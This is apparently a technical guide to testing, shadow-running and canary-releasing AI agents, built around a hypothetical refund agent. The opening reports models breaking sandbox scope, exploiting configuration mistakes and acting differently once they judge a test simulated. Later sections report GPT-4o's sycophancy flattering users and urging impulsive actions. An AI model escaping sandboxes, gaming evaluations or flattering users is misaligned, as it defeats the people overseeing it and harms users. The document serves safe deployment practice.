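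To test this, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same as the signs that the system was real became clearer, and it stopped only when they were unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A sandbox operator therefore can't rely on the agent to notice that the isolation has failed.

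### What the testers changed

Anthropic acknowledged that it had depended largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them with a list of practices for its partners:

- Verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- Let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real test, first by analysing its configuration and then by trying to get out. People should supervise closely, the model should stop and report if it succeeds, and the trial should have no internet access and ideally take place inside a second sandbox.
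- Confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent facing an impossible task often looks for one outside the permitted area.
- Write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". A statement that the agent has no access may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the run with a program that knows the permitted scope and can end the exercise.

Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review and set up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It also wants to recheck fictional names before each run, since somebody may register a matching domain at any time. The shop faces a small version of this problem when it invents email addresses for test customers, because a refund notice may reach a real person. The shop should use addresses on a domain it owns.

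Anthropic's review of its recent internal tests suggests why one check at the start is not enough. In runs that used its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems, but models had exploited various configuration mistakes. None of these led to harm outside the sandbox. These findings are Anthropic's own, and it has signed an agreement for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four incidents independently.

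The two companies differ somewhat on internet access. Irregular argues that some tests of hacking ability need a controlled connection, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate what they could do with the model. Anthropic allows no connection by default, but makes exceptions if Anthropic and the tester can reliably detect and halt a model that leaves its permitted scope. The refund agent needs no such exception, because it can do all its work with stand-ins.

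### Making tests resemble deployment

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR (2026) warned that this may have weakened the alignment results in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Developers try to make tests more realistic by basing them on real events. After the incidents, Anthropic recreated parts of them and added a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Its earlier tests had never combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. Developers can also restart a model from the middle of a recorded run, which gives it a real history to work from.

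In the recreated exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may not predict what they would do on a real network. Anthropic says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

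The shop's task is easier because it can use its own logs. It can replace customers' names and addresses in recorded conversations but keep the spelling mistakes, missing order numbers and contradictory records. Some tests can begin halfway through a conversation, and others can include an impossible request, such as a refund on an order that does not exist. Each fault found in live use can become a new test. When the shop updates the test set, it should rerun the old set too, because scores from different sets are not comparable.

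### Shadow mode on copied requests

Shadow mode uses the requests customers are making now rather than recorded conversations. Both versions receive the same requests at the same time, so a busy afternoon or an unusual group of customers affects them equally. Google, which calls the technique traffic teeing, says it can provide representative traffic but is often harder to set up than a simple canary. Copying all of the refund agent's traffic would roughly double the shop's bill for model calls, but copying 5% would add about 5% and still provide 5,000 pairs of conversations a day.

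Shadow mode works well for a system that only reads its input and returns an answer. Cloudflare's bot classifier gives each request a score, and a shadow copy's score has no effect on the next request, so engineers can compare the old and new scores. If the new version scored every request zero, as happened on part of Cloudflare's network in November 2025, the comparison would reveal it even without error codes.

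An agent's second step depends on what happened after its first. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. The live version asks for a photo, while the shadow version offers a replacement. The customer sees only the live version's request and sends a photo. The shadow version must then respond to a photo it never requested, from a customer who seems to have ignored its offer. Its next message may look confused even though the offer was sensible.

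Tool calls cause the same problem. If the shadow version tries to issue a refund, the shop discards the action, but the agent still needs a result to continue. The shop can return a simulated confirmation, but when the agent next reads the real order database, it finds no refund and may try again. The shop could instead replay the result that the live version received, but this makes sense only if both versions made the same call.

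Even similar versions can diverge within a few steps. If the new version chooses the same action as the old one 95% of the time at each step, all five actions match in 77% of conversations (0.95^5). In the other 23%, any steps after the first mismatch may rest on results that do not fit the new version's actions. The shop also most wants to understand these conversations, because the new version behaved differently in them.

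A partial remedy is to compare one step at a time. Before each step, the shop gives the shadow version the real conversation so far and records what it would do next, without carrying it out. This keeps the input real and shows where the two versions first disagree. It cannot show whether the shadow version would have recovered from a bad choice or made it worse.

Shared infrastructure can also distort the results. A cache stores recent answers so that a system can return them quickly. When the live agent looks up an order, the result goes into the cache, and the shadow version finds it there a moment later. Google points out that this inflates the rate of cache hits and makes performance measurements invalid. A separate cache avoids the problem, but it starts empty and makes the new version look too slow until it fills.

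The shadow version can also affect real customers. If both versions share a limit on requests to the model's supplier, the copied traffic may slow down live conversations. If they share a memory, the live agent may read notes about refunds that nobody paid. The most expensive mistake would be connecting the shadow version to the real payment service, which could pay every refund twice, at a cost of $400,000 a day. Giving the shadow version a credential that permits reading but not paying would prevent this, even if the software that discards its actions failed.

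In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a shadow stage adds to sandbox tests by upgrading a simulated robot's abilities over six rounds, each with 15 random variations. The shadow stage caught regressions that the sandbox tests alone had missed, a share they put at 40%. Their full procedure, which also included compatibility checks and monitoring, never activated an unsafe version. When they replaced each old version directly with the new one, unsafe activations reached 60% by the final round. The robot completed 67.4% of its tasks under the full procedure, compared with 72.9% under direct replacement.

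The 40% comes from a prototype in which the robot's working environment was simulated, so it is weak evidence of how many faults shadow mode would find in a refund agent. The refund agent also has customers who reply to it, unlike a robot's surroundings, and they can respond to a new version only after they receive its replies.

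## Choosing the size, length and measures of a canary

In a canary, real customers interact with the new version, and its mistakes cost money. The operator has to give it enough traffic to reveal a fault, but not so much that the fault does serious damage before anyone acts. They must also choose how to divide the traffic, how long to wait, which traffic to use as the control group, what to measure, and which results count as a pass.

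### Who receives the new version

An operator can assign traffic by request, session, user or machine. Assigning by request works only if each request doesn't depend on earlier ones. Google warns that a canary's reply to one request can change what the same client sends next. If that next request goes to the control group, the canary has altered the control group's behaviour. The new version of the refund agent might promise a refund that the old version refuses one message later. The shop should therefore keep each conversation on one version.

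Assigning each customer to one version is better still. If conversations are assigned separately, a customer whom the new version wrongly refuses may open another conversation and be paid by the old version. The customer then never complains, and the shop underestimates the harm. The drawback of assigning by customer is that conversations with the same customer tend to be similar, so 5,000 conversations with 3,000 customers give less information than 5,000 conversations with 5,000 customers.

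Splitting traffic by machine or by running copy of a program gives only coarse control over the canary's share when there are few copies. Dauginis and Chen's *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes how CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, started this way. For a service with two running copies, engineers added one copy of the new version and one fresh copy of the old version, so the canary received 25% of the traffic. The company later moved the split to its load balancer, the software that distributes requests, which can send any percentage to the canary.

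The operator should also check that the canary receives its intended share of customers. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, mention one experiment in which a faulty algorithm skewed the assignment, and another in which a data-cleaning step removed users from the test group in a way that depended on their results. Suppose 80,000 customers contact the shop in a day. A 5% canary should receive about 4,000 of them, and chance will rarely move that number by more than 125. If only 3,700 appear in the logs, the new version may be crashing before it saves a record. Its worst conversations would then be missing from the results, making it look healthier than it is.

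### Share and duration

A faulty release is harder to detect in the overall error rate when the canary receives a small share of traffic. In Google's example, a release that fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of traffic raises the overall error rate by only 1 percentage point, which engineers may be unable to distinguish from ordinary errors. If they split the error rate by version, they see about 20% for the canary and almost none for the control group. They can do this because each log entry includes the manifest's hash.

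Google suggests starting with a very small canary and looking only for clear signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. If it passes, a larger canary can test measures that need more data. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* gives 1% of traffic as an example of a small share. Google also advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results and make an emergency harder to understand.

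This advice limits how long a canary can run. A team that releases every day can't run each canary for a week. But a very short canary may miss the busiest hours, when faults related to heavy load appear. It can also be shorter than the measuring interval. If a canary lasts 30 minutes and the monitor counts errors per hour, the count includes errors from before the canary began.

A canary also has to last longer than the longest task. Google gives this rule for systems such as video encoders, where one job can take much longer than a web request, and adds that the same group of machines should handle a job from start to finish. The rule applies equally to agents. For example, if an agent processes refunds, some may wait up to ten days for the customer to return a parcel. After three days, the new version will have finished mostly quick cases, while the old version will also have finished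 slow ones that began before the canary. The new version will therefore look faster and probably more successful.

To avoid this, the shop can compare only cases from each group that started after the canary began. It can stop sending new customers to the canary after three days, but it should let open cases finish on the new version before judging them.

### The control group

The simplest method is to compare the service before and after the release. Google considers this risky because time is one of the largest causes of change in any measure. After a Monday release, it may compare a weekend with a working day. If refunds rise from 10% to 12% of conversations, the new version may be granting them too readily, or more customers may have opened damaged parcels over the weekend. This method also requires moving all traffic to the new version, so any fault affects every user.

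Lindon and Malek illustrate the problem with a streaming company's test of two sign-up pages. The data contradicted the assumption that each page had a constant success rate, but gave no evidence against the weaker assumption that the ratio between the two rates was constant. An operator that runs both versions at the same time needs only the weaker assumption.

Even when both versions run at the same time, the old one may have an unfair advantage because it has been running longer, so its caches are full and its memory use has settled. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, therefore recommend starting a fresh copy of the old version together with the canary, with the same number of machines and the same amount and type of traffic. For the refund agent, this matters when comparing response times. It should matter little for the accuracy of refunds, so there the shop can use all the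 remaining traffic as the control group and reach a result sooner.

Comparing a canary with a control group cannot reveal a fault that affects both equally. If the new version uses up the supplier's request limit, for example, both versions slow down and the difference between them stays small. Google therefore advises checking absolute limits as well, such as the service's reliability targets.

A fault can make the canary look better than the control group. Dauginis and Chen describe outages in which a new version changed a data format. Only the canary could read the new format, so the old version produced more errors. The comparison also missed deleted functions, because the canary had no measurements for them. CloudKitchens now follows important orders through all its services during a release.

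### Google's Canary Analysis Service

The operator also needs a rule that turns the measures into a decision. Google recommends choosing perhaps no more than a dozen measures and defining acceptable behaviour for each. Each extra measure raises the chance of a false alarm. If the shop tests 12 independent measures at the 5% level and any single failure blocks the release, it will block 46% of harmless releases (1 − 0.95^12). Testing each measure at about the 0.4% level reduces this to 5%.

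*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a service Google built to automate the decision whether to continue a rollout. A separate rollout tool installs the new version on a small group of machines or processes, then sends the service a list of the canary and control populations and the period to compare. The service returns a verdict but never changes a running system. The rollout tool then continues, reverses the change or alerts a person.

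Each check uses a statistical function to compare measurements over time from the canary with matching measurements from the control group, and returns a pass or a fail. One check might test whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control group, and another whether it loads a similar amount of data. If any check fails, the whole evaluation fails. The service returns "none" if it cannot reach a verdict because its own infrastructure is unavailable. It does not give a confidence score, because every rollout tool would then need its own rule for acting on the score.

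In 2018, the service evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day, including new programs, configuration and data files. It needed at least five minutes of data for each change. Most engineers did not have to configure it, because it could identify the type of program and choose suitable checks.

The automatic mode also learns what is normal. It looks up how often each statistical test failed during similar past changes. If a test usually fails for a particular program, the service ignores the failure, on the assumption that the measure fluctuates and that bad behaviour is rare. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that this can go wrong when a user keeps retrying a release with a dangerous anomaly, because each retry adds a failure to the history until the service treats the anomaly as normal.

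They expect the risk to shrink as users learn to trust the service and investigate its failures. But they also report incidents in which users ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. The shop could reduce the risk by counting all retries of one release as a single observation and requiring a manager's approval after the second failure.

The automatic tests also compare only relative changes, so they work poorly when a measure is normally zero. This weakness matters more for AI agents. Disclosures of another customer's address, for example, should be zero, so a rule about percentage increases is useless for them. The shop needs an absolute rule that a single disclosure fails the canary.

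Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the service prevented hundreds of serious outages, and say that groups at Google that did not use it had noticeably more of them. Those groups may have differed in other ways, and the team found the service's effect very hard to measure. One of the team's methods was to study major outages that the service had failed to prevent and add the missing features.

### The rank test in Kayenta

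Netflix and Google later built Kayenta, an open-source canary tool that works with the deployment system Spinnaker. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains Kayenta's default method, which uses a rank test, the Mann–Whitney U test.

The test compares every canary value with every control value and counts how often the canary's is higher. Suppose the canary's response times are 5, 7 and 9 seconds and the control group's are 4, 6 and 8. The canary is slower in six of the nine pairs. If there were no real difference, the canary would be slower in about half. Six out of nine could easily be chance, but the same proportion among thousands of pairs would be stronger evidence.

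Kayenta reports a difference only if its 98% confidence interval lies entirely outside a band that extends a quarter of the estimated difference on either side of zero. The difference must also exceed a limit set by the operator, such as a 20% increase. Kayenta then marks each measure as a pass or a failure and combines the results into a weighted score from 0 to 100, so unlike Google's internal service, it can pass a canary that failed a minor check. A large enough change in a measure that the operator has marked as critical sets the whole score to zero.

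A rank test does not assume that the data follow a bell curve, and one extreme value has little effect on the result. This helps with response times but can hide a rare, expensive mistake. If the agent pays one refund of $10,000 instead of $40, that refund becomes the highest value in the ranking, just as a refund of $500 would.

Noisy data can also produce a pass. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response time rises by 23%, above the permitted 20%, but the canary passes because the measurements vary too much to establish a difference. Missing data can have the same effect. By default, Kayenta excludes measures that have no data from the score, and a group with only such measures effectively scores 100. The canary fails automatically only if at least half of all measures have no data. The shop should mark essential measures as required, so that the canary fails if the logging program breaks.

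Davidovich and Chamley recommend at least 50 data points for each measure, which may take several hours to collect. They also suggest comparing the current version with itself, which should pass, and trying a version with a known fault, which should fail. The shop could run the faulty version in its sandbox. Waze, a navigation company that uses Spinnaker, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, but the article doesn't explain how Waze reached that figure.

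Fisher's exact test suits counts of rare events better than a rank test such as the Mann–Whitney test. With 5% of traffic, the refund agent's canary handles about 3.5 conversations a minute. If one in 1,000 ends in a wrong refund, a minute-by-minute series contains about five wrong refunds a day and is otherwise all zeros, which leaves a rank test few nonzero values to compare. CloudKitchens originally used the Mann–Whitney test for everything because it produced the fewest false alarms in the company's trials, but later added Fisher's exact test. Fisher's test takes the total number of failures and calculates how likely their split between the groups would be if both versions were equally good. For example, if two equally large groups have nine failures in total, at least eight would come from the canary by chance only about 2% of the time.

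### How many conversations the refund agent needs

Suppose the old version pays a wrong refund in 0.1% of conversations, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 0.2%. At full traffic, this would mean 100 additional wrong refunds a day, worth $4,000. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the number of conversations needed in the canary is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₂ × (1 − p₂) + p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ k] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

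where p₁ is the old rate, p₂ is the new rate, and k is the number of control conversations for each canary conversation. With two equal groups, k is 1 and each group needs about 23,500 conversations. With a 5% canary and all other traffic as the control group, k is 19 and the canary needs about 16,000. It handles 5,000 a day, so this takes just over three days.

The result is approximate because the canary would contain few wrong refunds, about 16 if nothing had changed and 32 if the rate had doubled. Another common formula, which pools the two groups' rates, gives about 10,700 conversations, but the larger number is safer.

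The table shows how the size of the canary affects the result. The last column covers a much worse fault, which makes every refund wrong and takes the shop 30 minutes to stop.

| Share of traffic | Conversations needed in the canary | Time needed | Additional wrong refunds by then, if the rate doubles | Wrong refunds in 30 minutes, if every refund is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,700 | 16 days | 16 | 2 |
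| 5% | 16,000 | 3.2 days | 16 | 10 |
| 20% | 17,600 | 21 hours | 18 | 42 |
| 50% | 23,500 | 11 hours | 24 | 104 |

A smaller canary hardly reduces the damage from the subtle fault, because the shop needs a certain number of wrong refunds to recognise the problem and a smaller share only makes it wait longer for them. The severe fault does more damage as the share grows, since detecting and stopping it takes some minutes at any share. The shop could therefore run a 1% canary for an hour to catch severe faults, then increase it to 5% or 20%. At 20% or more, the canary should run for at least a full day, even if it collects enough conversations sooner, so that it covers both busy and quiet hours.

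The shop must also be able to tell which refunds were wrong. A 5% canary of 16,000 conversations contains about 1,600 refunds, but the control group contains about 30,000. Checking them all by hand at two minutes each would take more than 1,000 hours. If the shop has no automatic check, it can reduce this work by comparing equal samples from the canary and the control group. These contain about 4,700 refunds in total and take 157 hours to check, but the 5% canary then has to run for almost five days.

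Detecting a change in a common event takes far less data. If the new version issues refunds in 20% of conversations instead of 10%, the same formula gives a sample size of about 130 canary conversations, which a 5% canary handles in under 40 minutes.

Rare events need far more. Suppose the new version reveals another customer's address once in 100,000 conversations. The chance that this happens at least once in a canary of 16,000 is

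1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^16,000 = 15%

so the canary has an 85% chance of missing it. After full release, it would happen about once a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the shop would need 300,000 conversations, which would take a 5% canary 60 days.

A canary with no such failures shows only that the rate is probably low. If a failure occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. With 16,000 clean conversations, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 5,300. At full traffic, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 19 failures a day. For harm this serious, the shop has to rely more on limiting what the agent can access.

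### Checking early without false alarms

The sample-size formula assumes that the shop tests the data once, at the end. Staff will want to check every day and stop the canary if the results look bad, but each check gives random variation another chance to cause a false alarm. According to Spotify's *peeking problem*, five checks at the 5% level produce a false alarm about 14% of the time. The figure would be 23% if the checks were independent, but each one includes the data from earlier checks.

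Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, saw developers at Netflix repeatedly run statistical tests that are designed to be run only once. They simulated 100 comparisons between identical groups and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 in each group. Two common tests, Mann–Whitney and Kolmogorov–Smirnov, gave false alarms in 57 and 64 of the simulations respectively, while Netflix's sequential test gave none.

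A sequential test demands stronger evidence at each look, so that the total risk of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however often people check. Netflix's test estimates, for every possible value, what share of the measurements lies at or below it, and draws an error band around each estimate. For a single look at n measurements, the band extends this far on each side:

√[ln(2 ÷ α) ÷ (2n)]

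where α is the accepted risk of error and ln is the natural logarithm. For unlimited looks, the distance becomes

0.85 × √[(ln ln(e × n) + 0.8 × ln(1612 ÷ α)) ÷ n]

where e is about 2.718. Suppose half of 1,000 replies arrived within two seconds. With α at 5%, the single-look band for the true share runs from 45.7% to 54.3%, while the sequential band runs from 41.3% to 58.7%. The sequential band is about twice as wide, so reaching the same precision takes about four times as much data. The test reports a difference when the bands for the canary and the control group no longer overlap at some value.

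Because this method compares all the values, it can detect problems that don't show up in an average. Netflix measures the delay between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. A new version might leave the average unchanged but cause very long delays for people with slow connections.

Lindon and colleagues describe two real canaries at Netflix. Their test detected an increase in the delay before a video starts after about 65 seconds in one, and a drop in successful video starts after about 11 seconds in the other. They say Netflix's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. The method's developers chose these two successes, and both depend on Netflix's huge volume of data. A 5% canary of the refund agent would handle about four conversations in 65 seconds.

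A test that stops only when it finds a fault might never end if the release is harmless, so Netflix added a rule for accepting a release. The developer decides in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, and the canary ends when the error bands rule out anything larger.

Lindon and Malek's test suits the refund agent better because it needs only counts. If both versions are equally good, each wrong refund has a 5% chance of coming from a 5% canary, even if the total number varies during the day. After x wrong refunds from the canary and y from the control group, the simplest form of the test calculates

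odds = [x! × y! ÷ (x + y + 1)!] ÷ (0.05^x × 0.95^y)

where x! means x × (x − 1) × … × 1, and 0! is 1. High odds are evidence that the canary's share of the wrong refunds is not 5%. If the shop raises an alarm when the odds reach 20, the risk of ever raising a false one is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often it checks. An alarm can also mean that the canary is better than the old version, so staff should look at the direction of the difference.

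If the first two wrong refunds both come from the canary, the odds are (1 ÷ 3) ÷ 0.05², or about 133, and the shop should stop. When every refund is wrong, a 5% canary produces one about every three minutes, so the alarm could sound after about six minutes if the shop can recognise a wrong refund at once. If the rate only doubles and wrong refunds arrive exactly as expected, the odds reach 20 after about 360 wrong refunds in both groups together, or roughly three and a half days. The shop waits slightly longer in this case but gets a much earlier alarm when the fault is severe.

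Netflix has studied a similar problem with customer-support calls. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon and Kallus, 2024) presents a test that continuously compares calls from two groups and estimates how many calls each version causes. The test allows for busy and quiet hours but assumes that calls arrive independently. A customer who calls five times about the same refund breaks that assumption, so the shop should count customers instead of calls.

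Schultzberg and Ankargren's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* advises operators to consider whether their data arrive continuously or in batches when they choose a method. If the shop receives graded refunds once a day and knows it will stop after five days, it can plan five checks and use a significance threshold of about 1.6% at each, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm near 5%. This group sequential design usually needs less data than a test that permits unlimited checks.

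### Measures for an agent's behaviour

An agent can pay a wrong refund without causing a crash, a software error or a delay, so the shop also has to measure what the agent decides and does, though each measure can mislead in its own way.

| Measure | Example for the refund agent | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | The customer does not return with the same problem within a week | A version that refunds everyone looks successful, and the result arrives late |
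| Graded samples | A person or model checks whether each sampled refund follows the policy | The grader makes mistakes, and the sample misses rare failures |
| Tool-call mix | Refunds make up 2% of the agent's tool actions | The mix can stay the same while refunds go to the wrong orders, or change because the agent has become more efficient |
| Escalations | The agent passes a conversation to a member of staff | A fall may mean that the agent solves more problems, or that it no longer asks for help when it should |
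| Cost | The price of model calls in each conversation | A fall may mean that the agent gives up early, and a few very long conversations can distort the average |

The shop can catch some of these errors by reading two measures together. If escalations fall and graded accuracy stays the same, the new version is probably solving more problems by itself. If escalations and accuracy both fall, it is probably handling cases it should pass on. Customer ratings need similar caution because customers like generous refunds. Harmful updates to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Code also got through evaluation and small-scale release.

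A grader's mistakes can also hide a real change. Suppose an automatic grader catches 90% of wrong refunds but also marks 1% of correct ones as wrong. When the true error rate doubles from 1% to 2% of refunds, the measured rate rises by less than half, from 1.89% to 2.78%. Detecting the change then takes about 2,800 canary refunds (five and a half days at 5% of traffic) instead of 1,600. The shop can estimate the grader's error rates by having a person recheck some of its decisions on refunds from both versions. Checking both is important because the grader may make different mistakes on the new version's writing style.

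New measures like these should not block releases immediately. CloudKitchens originally reversed a release whenever any check failed, so unreliable checks caused many unnecessary rollbacks. It now sorts checks into three levels. Some only record their results, others alert an engineer, and the most reliable reverse the release. Engineers track how often each check is right and promote those that perform well. According to Dauginis and Chen, canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. Compared with the previous quarter, the company caught 82% more bad releases with 28% more canaries. People labelled a random sample of the releases as good or bad and a language model classified the rest, so these numbers depend partly on the model's accuracy.

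## Harmful changes that passed evaluation and small-scale release

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of bad changes that got past their tests and small-scale releases. The three cases below involve an updated model, faults in the systems that run a model, and edits to a product built around one. In each case, users' complaints helped expose the problem.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

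In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a Reddit post by a person who said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

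OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

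The new version did well in offline evaluations and in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

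Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because users in the A/B test liked it. Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, OpenAI had identified the fault before launch and gave the warning too little weight.

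The release and its reversal took about five days:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began the rollout.
- Friday 25 April: the new version reached all users.
- Sunday 27 April: after two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable.

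At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the reversal. According to Fortune (2025), the earlier prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and match their "vibe".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI chose it to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

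The A/B test failed to detect the problem because OpenAI had used approval both to train the model and to judge it. A model trained to get more thumbs-up will probably get more in a test, whether or not its replies are better for users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

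The refund agent could fail in the same way. Suppose 12,000 customers a day ask for a refund. The old version correctly refuses 2,000 of them. Of those refused, 40% give it a good rating, compared with 90% of customers who receive a refund, so its overall approval is 81.7%. A new version that refunds everyone reaches 90% and costs the shop an extra $80,000 a day. After one day of a 5% canary, the measured improvement would be more than six standard errors, and a larger canary would only make the shop more confident in the wrong decision.

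A test for sycophancy could have caught the fault. For example, a tester could show the model the same poor business plan twice, attributing it once to the user and once to a stranger, and check whether the verdict changes. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

### Anthropic's infrastructure faults of 2025

In August and September 2025, Claude gave worse replies although Anthropic had not changed the models themselves. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in how the company routed requests and turned the model's probabilities into words. The last column of the table lists a measure that could have revealed each fault.

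| Fault | Dates | Requests affected | Measure that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Number of short requests reaching those servers |
| A wrong setting made servers produce out-of-place words and characters | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Number of Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts |
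| A compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable token from the choices | From 25–26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and probably to Opus 3 | Comparison of the selected tokens with an exact calculation |

The routing fault stayed small for 24 days. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change began sending many more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. The fix reached Anthropic's own platform by 16 September and Amazon's Bedrock service by 18 September.

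The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users received many bad replies and others received none.

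Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model by hand, and deploys changes to small canary groups first. It says its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If misrouted requests failed 10 percentage points more often than other requests, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall failure rate by 0.08 percentage points, and misrouting 16% would raise it by 1.6. An evaluation sent directly to a correctly configured server would show no change.

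The compiler fault was hard to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related error. Engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had hidden. The deeper fault appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, and it also changed with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on.

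Users began reporting worse replies in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

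### The Claude Code regressions of 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, describes three changes to Claude Code that made its work worse. The changes did not affect direct customers of the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium because long periods of reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic knew about this trade-off but misjudged how much users would mind, and they soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and the company restored high effort on 7 April. Anthropic could have caught the misjudgement in a canary release by asking users which trade-off they preferred,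 or by comparing how often users at each setting had to correct the agent's work.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code meant to save users money. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once. A bug made it do so again on every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools strangely. The bug also caused extra cache misses, which Anthropic believes used up users' allowances faster.

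This change passed human and AI reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after the release. A test would have caught the error if it had left a session idle for over an hour, continued it for several turns, and then counted the stored blocks of reasoning.

Staff did not notice the fault in their own use, partly because many of them ran a version of Claude Code for testing new features instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard to reproduce. One changed how Anthropic's internal servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

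On 16 April, Anthropic released its model Opus 4.7 together with a new instruction in Claude Code's system prompt. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic had found no decline in several weeks of internal testing. After the release, it ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports one Reddit user's claim that similar instructions remained after the withdrawal.

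Anthropic found the complaints hard to interpret because each change affected different sessions at different times. Suppose users complain about 1% of sessions on average, and the daily rate normally varies between 0.8% and 1.2%. A fault that triples complaints in 5% of sessions raises the overall rate only to 1.1%. A second fault of the same size in a different 5% raises it to 1.2%, still within the normal range. If engineers then fix one fault, the rate falls only to 1.1%, and the fix may seem not to have worked. Counting complaints separately for previously idle sessions, or for each effort setting, would show a rate of 3% in the affected group.

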